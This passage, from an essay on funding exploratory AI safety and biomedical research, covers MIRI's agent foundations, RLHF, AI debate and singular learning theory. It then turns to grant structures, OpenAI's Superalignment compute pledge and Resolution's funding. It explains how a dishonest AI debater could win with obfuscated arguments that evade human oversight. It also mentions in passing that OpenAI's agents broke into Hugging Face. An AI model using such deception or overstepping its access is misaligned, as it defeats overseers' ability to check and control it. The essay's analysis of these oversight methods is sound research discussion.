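Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues worked forwards from 101 articles, published in six leading basic science journals in 1979–83, that clearly promised a major treatment or form of prevention. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* reports what had become of these technologies about twenty years later. Researchers had tested 27 of them in a randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one positive result. Five were in licensed use, and only one was in wide use.

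A newer count, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, covers 281 treatments at least ten years after they were first tested in animals. Half had reached a study in people and 40% a randomised trial, but regulators had approved only 5%. Discoveries that do reach patients take a median of 24 years to get from the laboratory to the first highly cited study in people, according to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, so a forward count that stops after twenty years will miss some.

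These figures are bad news for funders who rely on promised uses. Each of the 101 articles was written by people who knew their subject and had finished their experiments, and each named an application, but almost none of those applications came into wide use. The figures don't show that blue-skies research does better, because nobody followed a matching group of articles that promised no application.

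A technology was about ten times as likely to reach tests in people when a company's scientists were among the authors. That may be because companies choose well, or because they can pay for trials. Results in animals were a poor guide. Of 1,026 stroke treatments that researchers had tried in animals, those that went on to human trials had worked no better in the animals than those that did not.

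*Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* describes an attempt to predict a paper's usefulness from other scientists' early reactions to it. A paper counts as useful if clinical researchers later cite it, a measure that would have included nearly all the discoveries behind recent Nobel Prizes in medicine. Funders don't have these reactions when they read a proposal, but the reactions could help them decide whether to renew a grant.

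### Agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

AI safety is too young for counts like these, but a few lines of research have lasted long enough to compare with what people expected of them. They are well known partly because they attracted money or found a use, so they can't show how often such research succeeds either.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, spent much of the 2010s on agent foundations. Its researchers expected that making advanced AI safe would require a better theory of reasoning, including how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it can't yet prove. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to review the institute's papers. Open Philanthropy concluded that the institute had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential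 to reduce risk compared with other work it could fund. It likened the papers to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 anyway. Hardly anyone else had worked on these problems for long, so Open Philanthropy was unsure who was qualified to judge them. It also thought the institute had done good that would have been hard to predict, such as describing the alignment problem in detail before almost anyone else.

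The reviewers soon disagreed more sharply. The institute had published a paper on logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to unproved statements so that no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited money by betting against them. A respected machine-learning researcher with no close ties to the institute reviewed the paper and was very impressed. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical of the institute's work, but the funder now saw a stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from other work. In 2017 it awarded the institute $3.75 million over three years. Further grants of about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, the last partly from another donor, brought the total to roughly $14.6 million.

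Meanwhile the institute had put much of its effort into new research directions, which it started in 2017 and mostly kept secret. In December 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed, meaning that neither of its research leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

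The failure in 2020 does not show that the sceptics of 2016 were right, because they had reviewed a different line of research, agent foundations, which continued alongside the one that failed. Better evidence for their view comes from Resolution, a non-profit founded in 2026 to work on alignment theory. Its founders wrote that none of the existing theory non-profits had yet changed how developers build frontier models. They still think some ideas from agent foundations could be combined with current methods, and include the subject among their own bets.

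Even if agent foundations never produces anything useful, a funder would learn little from this about who judged it better. Suppose the sceptics gave it a 1% chance of a major success by now and the enthusiasts gave it 10%. Without such a success, someone who trusted the two groups equally at the start should now favour the sceptics by only about 52% to 48%. Open Philanthropy knew in 2016 that the research would probably not succeed, but it had no good way to tell which estimate was right, and it still wouldn't ten years later.

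### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of safety research that found a use. Paul Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, published an influential version in 2017. A person watches two short clips of an AI system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, r, with

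probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B = eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ ÷ (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾)

The system then trains itself to earn high scores. The backflip on Krakovna's list is hard to write down as a formula, but a simulated robot learned it from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues hoped the method would eventually let powerful systems serve complex human values instead of only the simple goals that people can program.

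Researchers at OpenAI, including Geoffrey Irving, soon tried the method on language models. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach. Resolution, which Irving co-founded, now describes the method as the main technique for aligning models.

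The prediction that the method would work on complex goals was therefore right, and a funder could have believed it in 2017 because a demonstration already existed. The research was fairly directed, with a known problem and a quick test, so it is stronger evidence for the value of early tests than for the value of following curiosity.

It is much less clear whether the method has made the world safer. In a 2023 essay, Christiano argued that researchers needed a basic solution before they could study the harder problems, and that developers would soon have found something similar without him. Critics replied that the method made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which drew money and talent into building more capable models.

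The method can also fail in new situations. DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that when his team also taught Sparrow to write poetry, it readily wrote extremely racist poems. He also expects systems to learn bad habits from judges weaker than themselves, much as a Go program trained against one weak opponent learns tricks that fail against a strong one.

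In 2017, nobody could have told a funder with much confidence whether a method that made AI systems more useful would also speed up their development. Even in hindsight, people disagree about whether it did, because they disagree about what would have happened without the method.

### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of an AI system argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which gave more true and useful information. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge might not need to understand the whole subject.

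The proposal relied on an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are to solve or check. A judge with limited time can check answers to problems in the class NP, where every correct answer has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class most experts believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues also ran a toy experiment in which a weak judge saw only six pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. When two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

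These results didn't show that debate would work with real arguments and people. The paper stated the assumption that debate depends on, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and said that people would have to test it. Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, then ran debates between people about physics problems, in front of judges who didn't know the answers. She and her colleagues found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them.

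The researchers couldn't fix the last problem, known as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could make a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither side could find. Suppose the argument has 100 steps, one is wrong, and the honest debater doesn't know which. If the judge has time to check only one step, the chance of finding the mistake is 1%. The honest debater can say there is a mistake somewhere, but could say the same if the argument were correct.

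Later results have been mixed. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without a debate. In 2025 Irving and two colleagues proposed new debate rules that avoid obfuscated arguments in theory, but only when an argument doesn't depend too heavily on small changes in the probabilities of its steps.

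In 2026, Irving told 80,000 Hours that the field still had no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that the problem could affect any method in which AI systems help people supervise AI. He also said that current models lose track of an argument after a couple of exchanges, whereas people can argue for hours, so experiments with these models reveal little about much more capable debaters. But he hasn't given up on this kind of research, and Resolution is funding more of it.

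In 2018 a funder could not have known that debate would run into this problem. But the authors had named the assumption most likely to fail, and Barnes could test it with people long before any AI system could debate well. A funder could therefore have paid for the proposal and the human experiments and learnt about the main obstacle within about two years. It is still uncertain whether anyone can overcome that obstacle, so ending the funding at that point would have meant betting that nobody could.

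### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory has the longest history of the four, and its early stages were the hardest to foresee. It begins with a fact about statistics. When a simple model with d adjustable numbers learns from n examples, statisticians can measure how well it balances accuracy against complexity with a quantity called the free energy, which is approximately

n × (average error) + (d ÷ 2) × log n

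A lower score is better, so an extra number is worth adding only if it reduces the error enough. The formula assumes that only one setting of the numbers is best. Neural networks break this assumption because many settings of the weights produce exactly the same behaviour. From the 1990s, the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out a replacement for d ÷ 2, called the learning coefficient and written λ, which can be much smaller.

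For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and the correct output is always zero. Any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 always gives the correct output, and on a graph these settings form two lines that cross at a singularity. The old formula gives 1, half the number of weights, but λ is only ½, the same as for an ordinary model with one weight. A large network can therefore behave like a much simpler one, which may help to explain why it performs well on new examples.

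To calculate λ, Watanabe used a theorem about removing singularities from geometric shapes. Heisuke Hironaka had proved it in 1964 as pure mathematics. Hironaka would not have mentioned neural networks or AI safety if a funder had asked him for a theory of change. Watanabe did study learning systems, but his aim was to understand them statistically.

The link to AI safety came much later, in 2023, when the pure mathematician Daniel Murfet and the other founders of Timaeus argued that networks develop their internal structure in stages, and that λ should change when a new stage begins. If so, researchers might notice a dangerous ability or goal while it was forming. They could test the claim about stages and λ fairly quickly. Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, but researchers can estimate it by making small random changes to the trained weights and measuring how fast the error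 rises. In small language models, changes in the estimate matched stages of learning.

By 2026 the work had reached models with billions of parameters, according to Resolution, which several people from Timaeus helped to found. This answers the obvious early doubt that the mathematics would ever be practical for large models, but it doesn't yet show that the theory makes models safer. Resolution's founders expect the theory to show when to intervene in a model's training, but other research would have to determine what behaviour to aim for. They were raising money and hiring when they wrote this, so they had a reason to present the theory's progress favourably.

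A funder in 2023 was much better placed to foresee useful results than one in 1964, because the theory existed and its supporters had made a prediction about real networks that small experiments could check. Ngo's claim about breakthroughs fits Hironaka's theorem well, while the DeepMind team's advice fits the work at Timaeus. Mathematicians also proved thousands of other theorems in the 1960s, most of which have had nothing to do with AI. Hironaka's case shows that a funder could not have picked the useful theorem, but it doesn't show that paying for theorems was a good way to make AI safe.

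### What a fair test would need

All these histories rely on people judging what was foreseeable after they know what happened. To find out how much they can foresee, funders would have to record forecasts when they make each grant, and later check them for the failures as well as the successes. Each forecast would need a probability, a date and an outcome that an outsider could recognise. For example, "Debate will help with oversight" is too vague to check, but "By 2020, dishonest debaters will win fewer than a quarter of debates between people" would have been clear enough.

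Funders would also need a separate forecast for each step. In 2017, people could have asked how likely it was that learning from human feedback would work on language models, that companies would adopt it, and that it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The first two questions would have had clear answers by 2023, but the third would still have none. A funder who recorded only the first two forecasts might wrongly conclude from their success that the research had reduced the risk.

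To show foresight, a funder would have to give higher odds to the projects that later succeed than to those that fail. If 5% of its grants succeed and it gave each a 5% chance, its forecasts were accurate on average but no help in choosing between projects. Ideally, it would also forecast the results of applications it rejects and follow those researchers, many of whom will find money elsewhere. Otherwise it can't learn whether it turned down the best projects.

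Comparing how often blue-skies and directed research lead to major successes would take far more grants than the field has. Suppose 2% of blue-skies grants led to a major success and 1% of directed grants did. Someone would need to follow about 2,300 grants of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Forecasts about earlier steps, such as whether a theory's first prediction will hold, would produce evidence much sooner because those steps succeed or fail more often.

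A form that covers only expected results would miss surprises like the one Liggins had with his lambs. Years later, judges who haven't seen the original forecasts could list each grant's most valuable result, and someone else could check whether the applicant or the funder had mentioned it beforehand. If the biggest successes were mostly results nobody had mentioned, from projects that forecasters had rated no higher than the rest, that would be strong evidence for Ngo's view. If forecasters had usually named the result and given it better odds than its rivals, funders would have good reason to keep asking for a theory of change.

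## How organisations can protect exploratory work

Forecasts like these take years to check, and many exploratory projects end sooner because the people who allocate an organisation's money, computers and staff have more urgent uses for them. The organisation theorist James March gave the classic explanation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He distinguished exploitation, in which an organisation uses and refines what it already knows, from exploration, in which it looks for something new. He argued that the returns from exploration are less certain than those from exploitation, come later, and arise further from the people who made the decision.

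Suppose a lab has two teams with equal budgets. Each quarter, the team doing urgent work has an 80% chance of producing a benefit of 1, visible by the end of the quarter. The exploring team has a 5% chance each quarter of producing a benefit of 40, but nobody will know for three years. The exploring team's work is worth more on average, at 2 per quarter against 0.8. After two years, though, the urgent team will have had about six visible successes and the exploring team none. A manager who moves money towards whatever has worked so far may well have closed the exploring team. March thought that organisations which adapt this way tend to become effective in the short run and "self-destructive in the long run".

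Exploration can also disappear without anyone cutting it. March simulated an organisation whose members learnt its accepted beliefs while it learnt from the members who were right more often. When members learnt slowly, the organisation ended up knowing more, because people kept their unusual ideas long enough for it to adopt the good ones. Some staff turnover also helped. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but more of what they knew was new to the organisation.

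*Exploration and Exploitation* is one of the best-known articles in its field, but *Revisiting James March (1991)*, a 2018 review of the work that followed it, still called for more research on what leads organisations to explore. There is better evidence about long grants that allow for failure, which are one way to protect exploratory work.

### Long grants that tolerate failure

The economist Gustavo Manso worked out what kind of contract would encourage exploration. It should tolerate early failure, reward long-term success and give researchers prompt feedback. The long-term reward is meant to keep researchers from using the freedom to fail as a chance to do nothing. The funder also has to commit in advance to continuing after a bad start, even if stopping would then look sensible, because researchers will otherwise avoid any idea that might start badly.

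Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tested this on American biologists. Their paper, *Incentives and Creativity*, opens with Mario Capecchi, who in 1980 asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and urged him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. Four years later it had worked, and the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice. Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. He has admitted that without good results in time, his funding would have ended abruptly.

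A standard NIH grant typically lasts three years and pays for a particular project, and reviewers often want to see preliminary results before approving it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, usually appoints a biologist for five years and lets them change direction at any time. At renewal, the scientist submits only five papers and a short plan, then defends the work before a panel of eminent researchers. Anyone who isn't renewed gets two more years of money while they look for another funder.

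The programme ended the appointments of about 16% of the investigators in the study at their first review, and 28% of those who reached the second. A scientist's publication and citation record affected only the second decision, so the first review seems to have been as lenient as the institute's administrators and scientists believed.

Howard Hughes picks outstanding people, so a simple comparison would give the programme credit for their talent. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 investigators appointed in 1993–95 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and still depended largely on NIH grants. From each scientist's earlier papers, NIH funding, field and other characteristics, they estimated the probability, p, that Howard Hughes would appoint someone like that. They then gave each prize winner a weight proportional to

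p ÷ (1 − p)

A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment has a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance about 0.11, so the comparison depends mostly on prize winners who could easily have been appointed. Azoulay and colleagues left out 49 scientists who had no real counterpart in the other group. In their preferred method, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any fixed difference between the groups.

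By this method, the programme raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the top 1% by about 97%. The investigators also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, although this estimate comes from a less demanding comparison, without the before-and-after step. Their papers covered newer topics and overlapped less with their earlier subjects.

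The increase in failures matters because talent alone can't easily explain it. If the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had merely picked rising stars, they should have had more successes but not more failures. Azoulay and colleagues accept that the selection panel might have spotted people who were about to take more risks anyway, but argue that this is unlikely, partly because universities nominate the candidates and scientists can't apply.

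The benefit took years to appear. The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years after appointment, and the Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who had evaluated the programme at the end of a typical NIH grant would have concluded that it had no effect.

### How far the biology result applies to AI safety

Howard Hughes investigators also had more money than NIH grantees and published no more papers per dollar. The study therefore can't show that a funder with a fixed budget would do better by giving fewer, longer grants. It also can't separate the effects of longer funding, freedom and expert feedback, because every investigator got all three.

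The investigators were among the best biologists of their generation, and most had been running their own laboratories for several years. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to less exceptional people. AI safety has few researchers with a comparable record, and a funder who offered newcomers five years of freedom would have to guess who will do well. Citations are also a worse measure of success in AI safety than in biology, because a paper that helps companies train more capable models could be cited thousands of times and still make the world more dangerous.

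Good feedback may be the hardest feature to copy. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They can't give every researcher the kind of criticism that a Howard Hughes panel gives. Researchers need to be told when they are wrong, even if their funding protects their jobs. In his reply to Braun, Shlegeris blamed the ambitious mood of mechanistic interpretability for making the research substantially worse, and wished people had been much more careful in their claims about progress.

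The wait of four or five years for results may be too long. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, told 80,000 Hours that he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will most likely arrive in two to three years. Five-year appointments made now would pay off too late if he is right, but they could be very valuable if superintelligence takes ten or twenty years, as he hopes.

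Some features of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's funding would be easy to copy whatever the timeline. A funder can make the first review lenient and guarantee money for a period after it declines to renew a grant, so that people don't immediately lose their jobs when a project fails. It should also check who gets the freedom to explore. Howard Hughes supports a named scientist who runs a laboratory, whereas large AI safety grants usually go to organisations, and a non-profit with five years of unrestricted money can still give its staff two-week deadlines.

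### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Much AI safety research needs computing power as well as salaries. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this effort. This wasn't blue-skies research, because the team had a set problem and a deadline. But the work was years away from helping any product, and it competed for chips with teams whose work would help products sooner.

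Everyone Fortune (2024) interviewed for a report that May said the team never got close to 20%. One of them said OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the amount. The promise could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Researchers who started a new project between the quarterly budget meetings could ask for extra chips, but according to Quartz's summary of the same reporting, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, repeatedly turned the team down.

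Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, as OODA Loop reported. By August, several more of the company's safety researchers had left, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

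OpenAI maintained that it was keeping its promise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it in 2024 as a commitment to spend at least 20% of computing resources on safety across the whole company. A company-wide commitment is much easier to meet, because it can include safety work on products about to launch. But OpenAI had made the promise when it introduced the Superalignment team, and people inside and outside the company had understood it as the team's budget.

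The wording of OpenAI's pledge would have caused trouble even if the company had been generous. Suppose the computing power secured by July 2023 could deliver an amount C per year, and the company's total then doubled annually, so that it used C, 2C, 4C and 8C over four years, or 15C altogether. If the team received 20% of C every year, it would get 0.8C over the four years, or about 5% of the total. If it received 5% of C every year, it would get 0.2C, or 1.3%. A fifth of the total would be 3C, fifteen times as much as 0.2C. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a second-hand summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's real share at 1–2%.

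A company that wanted to keep a promise of computing time for exploratory work could define it as a share of the chip-hours it uses each month, let the team use its share without asking for approval, and have an outsider check the logs. The team would also need permission to save unused hours, because it can't predict in March what an experiment in May will need when that depends on what it finds in April.

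*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that companies have less reason than one might expect to wait until they know which safety research will work before reserving chips for it. In its economic model, a lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Among the fixed shares that Gan tested, the lab lost little by committing to one before knowing how well safety research would work, unless that research also made models more capable. In the baseline version, moving computing power from customers to safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

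Those percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can check, but the exception is relevant to blue-skies work on how networks learn, which can also help with capabilities. Reserving chips for safety wouldn't guarantee any for exploration, because a safety department with a fifth of a company's chips could use all of them to test next month's model.

### Reserved time

Researchers need time to explore as well as computing power. Before Google's stock market listing in 2004, its founders told investors that they encouraged employees to spend 20% of their time on whatever the employees thought would most benefit the company. The founders credited this arrangement with early versions of Google News and a successful advertising product, and said that most of the risky projects failed. The arrangement is attractive because employees can try an idea without getting approval first.

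When staff get a day a week for their own projects, as with Google's 20% time, managers still judge them mainly on their other work. Marissa Mayer, an early Google employee who later ran Yahoo, said that 20% time was really 120% time, because people did it on top of a full job. A day a week also breaks up work that requires researchers to hold many details in mind.

The two-week time-boxes that Nanda's team uses avoid both problems, because researchers explore full-time and nobody expects other work from them. They suit questions that someone can begin to answer by looking inside a model, but they wouldn't have helped Watanabe much, because his theory took years.

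### Meta's fundamental research laboratory

An organisation can go further and put its exploratory researchers in a separate laboratory under a director who shares their aims. Facebook, now Meta, did this in 2013 when it hired the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun to start its FAIR laboratory. FAIR did fundamental AI research, not safety research, and its scientists published most of what they found. They created the first of Meta's Llama language models and PyTorch, which became the standard software for building neural networks.

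By 2025, Meta was worried about falling behind other AI companies, so it set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made FAIR one of its four parts. Alexandr Wang, the division's head, told staff that ideas from FAIR should feed into the training of Meta's largest models. In October 2025 he announced about 600 job cuts across FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but spared the new group building the most capable models. He said a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

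A month later LeCun said he would leave at the end of the year to start a company and continue his research on systems that learn how the physical world works, which he considers more promising than language models. In 2026 he was doing this work at the company, AMI Labs, so one of FAIR's best-known lines of exploratory research now depends on outside investors.

FAIR's freedom lasted for about a decade, far longer than most grants, and Meta got a great deal from it. Meta's leaders then gave the laboratory a new purpose, supplying ideas for the largest models, and cut its staff two months later. The figure of 600 covers several teams, so we can't tell from it how much of the fundamental research Meta gave up. A separate director can protect researchers from other managers, but not from the people who appoint the director.

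### Resolution's way of dividing authority

Resolution is trying to build in protection for exploratory work from the start. Irving, Daniel Murfet of Timaeus and several colleagues launched it as Sequent in June 2026. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, many of them at a shared office in Berkeley. Its first research areas include scalable oversight (methods in which AI systems help people supervise AI, such as debate), learning theory, agent foundations, philosophy and the study of personas.

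Resolution calls its structure federated. A handful of research directors, who report to Irving, each run an area and have substantial autonomy over its direction, culture and hiring. The areas aren't fixed and will depend partly on which directors join. The founders hope to keep what makes small teams succeed, such as strong leadership and little time spent on coordination.

The right to hire may matter most. A director who can choose the question but has to take staff from a central pool will get people whom somebody else selected for another purpose. In March's simulation, newcomers were useful because their beliefs differed from the organisation's, and a central hiring committee could easily screen out such people. Directors can also screen them out by hiring people who agree with them, but with several directors hiring separately, there would at least be some differences between their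 teams.

Resolution's directors all answer to Irving, so their autonomy depends on him continuing to grant it. His unusually broad experience of the field is a good reason to trust him with this, but a founder can leave or change his mind under pressure. Resolution would protect its directors better if their budgets ran for a fixed number of years and Irving could end one early only for stated reasons.

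### Staying outside the labs

Resolution's founders considered joining an existing AI company, which would have given them access to frontier models, good security and a view of how developers train those models. They gave two reasons for staying out. The first was that they may find only obstacles to alignment, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside". The second was what they call the "pull to uniformity". They believe that most safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few bets, nearly all experimental. A researcher who joins a lab on the promise of doing something different might still find it hard to resist the urgent work.

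This fits March's explanation well, and Irving's account of the labs fits it even better. He told 80,000 Hours that the labs do hardly any theory because experiments have repeatedly worked, which makes it hard for people there to step away from them. He thinks the labs might be right, but he wants the field to pursue both theory and experiments.

Irving also thinks that many safety researchers at the labs should leave. A lab already has many of them and would partly make up for losing one, so a government or non-profit would gain more than the lab lost. He is comparing the value of one extra person in each place, and doesn't want everybody to leave at once. He is recruiting, so he has an interest in the argument.

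People in independent organisations can still feel drawn to urgent work. Resolution's founders expect to feel this pull in their own organisation, and hope to resist it by making variety part of the culture and supporting other independent groups. Independent organisations also still need access to the labs' models. The founders expect some of the best models to stay private for long periods, and think labs may share them only with organisations that have invested heavily in security. An organisation that needs a company's permission to use its models has a reason to criticise it quietly, which makes the plan to be loud less reliable than it sounds.

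### A $160 million grant

Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million. Of this, $108 million is a base amount and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant pays for people, running AI models, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not for training large models. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. It had originally hoped to raise $100–150 million and has no other funder yet.

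The grant equals about 16% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI grants in 2026, though Resolution will presumably spend it over several years. It is very large for an AI safety non-profit, and shows great confidence in research that the founders themselves say could all fail.

The conditions don't require a discovery, which is good for exploration because Resolution can drop a bad idea without losing the remaining $52 million. But a condition based on hiring rewards growth. If the directors find only 30 people they want to hire, the organisation will have a financial reason to hire others.

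Having a single funder lets researchers spend their time on research instead of on ten different reports, but it puts all their work at risk if that funder changes its mind. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, came to view the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considerably more favourably within a year. If the funder loses confidence in Resolution, all of Resolution's research areas will be in trouble at once, including any that are going well. Resolution plans to raise money from several sources, but only after it has shown that AI systems can speed up its research.

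### Whether size protects exploration or narrows it

The founders want a large organisation for practical reasons. Good security costs about as much for several research areas as for one, so the areas can share it. The founders also expect a large organisation to raise money more easily than many small ones. And they want researchers in each area to help those in the others. Work on oversight, for example, might supply the target behaviour that singular learning theory can't. If separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will have very few chances to combine partial successes.

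This argument has some merit. Timaeus and the government team that Irving led would have struggled to afford the engineers and computing power that Resolution plans to pay for. A small group that spends half its time raising money can't do much exploratory work, even if it is free to choose what it studies.

However, close contact made Zollman's simulated scientists faster but more likely to settle on the wrong answer, so the right amount of contact depends on how much time is left. Large organisations also tend to be slower. Irving recalled that the UK AI Security Institute was less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, but became somewhat more bureaucratic as it grew.

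Resolution's bets also share assumptions, even though their subjects differ. Everyone who joins must agree that alignment research should aim for higher confidence and make heavy use of automation. The founders aren't confident that automation will work in time. If it doesn't, all the areas will be set back together, much like the ten programmes that shared an assumption in the earlier example. Ten independent groups would probably include a few that had never relied on automation.

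The effect on the rest of the field may be larger. Resolution admits that the field is short of experienced researchers who could help found new organisations, and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting them. It doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and worries that this could reduce their opportunities. If it hires someone from a group that is only just large enough to make progress, the field may lose a research direction that nobody at Resolution is working on.

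Resolution has a small budget for passing money on to other groups, and says it will encourage funders to support them. This could help, but small groups would be asking for money from the organisation most likely to hire their staff. It would be better for a funder to pay these groups directly, before they lose people.

Funders may favour large organisations because they have too few grantmakers, whether or not size is good for the research. One grant of $160 million takes much less staff time than 160 grants of $1 million. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving has been shifting from waiting for applications to seeking out founders and filling gaps, which takes far more staff time per dollar, and it closed an open call for proposals to make the change. If a shortage of grantmakers is why funders favour large organisations, hiring more of them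 would protect exploratory work more than another large grant would.

I expect an organisation's size to help most with things that small groups can't buy, such as secure access to frontier models, and to do the most harm where it replaces independent judgement about what to study.

### Money that rises and falls with AI companies

Long grants are only as reliable as the wealth behind them. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a new charitable fund. In late October 2026, *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat, put the possible value of that stake at $100 billion. Three weeks later, a version in Digital Journal, also titled *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), valued the same pledge at about $70 billion because the expected price of the company had fallen.

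The sums are still very large. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, and even less to exploratory research, but Resolution's founders hope to receive some of it.

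Stan warns that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". For example, Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, depends on funding from Coefficient Giving. A critic could add that donors who own AI shares may not want to fund work whose conclusions would lower the value of those shares. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism, the movement behind much safety funding, has already grown too close to the companies. Owning shares doesn't prove that donors interfere, and Coefficient Giving has funded plenty of work that embarrasses AI companies. But an organisation that stays out of the labs to speak freely should care where its money comes from.

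Having more funders helps less if they all own AI shares, because a crash would hit them all at once. Chen passed on a figure of a 10% chance of a crash over two years. If that rate held, the chance of at least one crash would be 23% during a five-year appointment and 41% over ten years.

One commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI companies had crashed. That could be true of urgent work on the next model, but it seems to me that funding for blue-skies research would be worth more after a crash. AI progress would probably slow, leaving more time for research that takes ten years. The money would disappear just when slow, exploratory work had the best chance of being useful.

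Donors can deal with much of this by selling some of their AI shares now and holding the money in other assets for long grants. They could also pay several years of a grant upfront, so that grantees' salaries don't depend on next year's share price. Donors who sell would miss further gains on those shares if AI companies keep growing, but they would have plenty of money in that case. Paying early means giving up the power to stop a bad project, but according to Manso's theory, donors should make that commitment anyway.

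### Evidence that protection works

The best test would be a lottery like the one Krakovna suggested, which would also remove the main doubt about the Howard Hughes study. A funder could select researchers who all deserve support, then randomly give some of them five years of unrestricted funding and the others ordinary grants of the same annual value. Apart from chance, any later difference between the two groups would be due to the terms of their funding.

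Such a trial would be far too small to compare major successes, which would take thousands of grants, but it could show whether protection changes what researchers do. Suppose 20% of researchers on ordinary grants drop their original question for a better one, and 50% of those on protected grants do. A trial with about 39 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Outside researchers who don't know which type of grant each person had could judge whether the new questions were really new.

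The trial should count failures too. If protected researchers produce no more dead ends than anyone else, they probably aren't taking more risks, and the funder is only paying to make them more comfortable. More dead ends alone wouldn't prove that they are taking risks, since lazy or careless people produce them as well. Azoulay and colleagues' result was convincing because they found an increase in both the best and the worst papers.

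Inside companies, simpler records would help. A lab that promises computing power could publish each team's share every quarter and the requests the lab refused. An outsider could list Resolution's research areas now and check in two years how many are still doing the work their directors came to do and how many have moved to urgent problems. The outsider could also track the groups Resolution hired from. If those groups had kept going and Resolution's directors were still pursuing different ideas, its size would have protected exploration. It would have narrowed the field if several groups had closed and their former members were all working on one method.

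## How to choose and judge exploratory programmes before they succeed

Funders have to choose who gets long grants and reserved computing power before the work has produced anything. Most science funders ask a panel of experts to score the proposals, then fund the highest-scoring ones.

### Whether panels can pick winners

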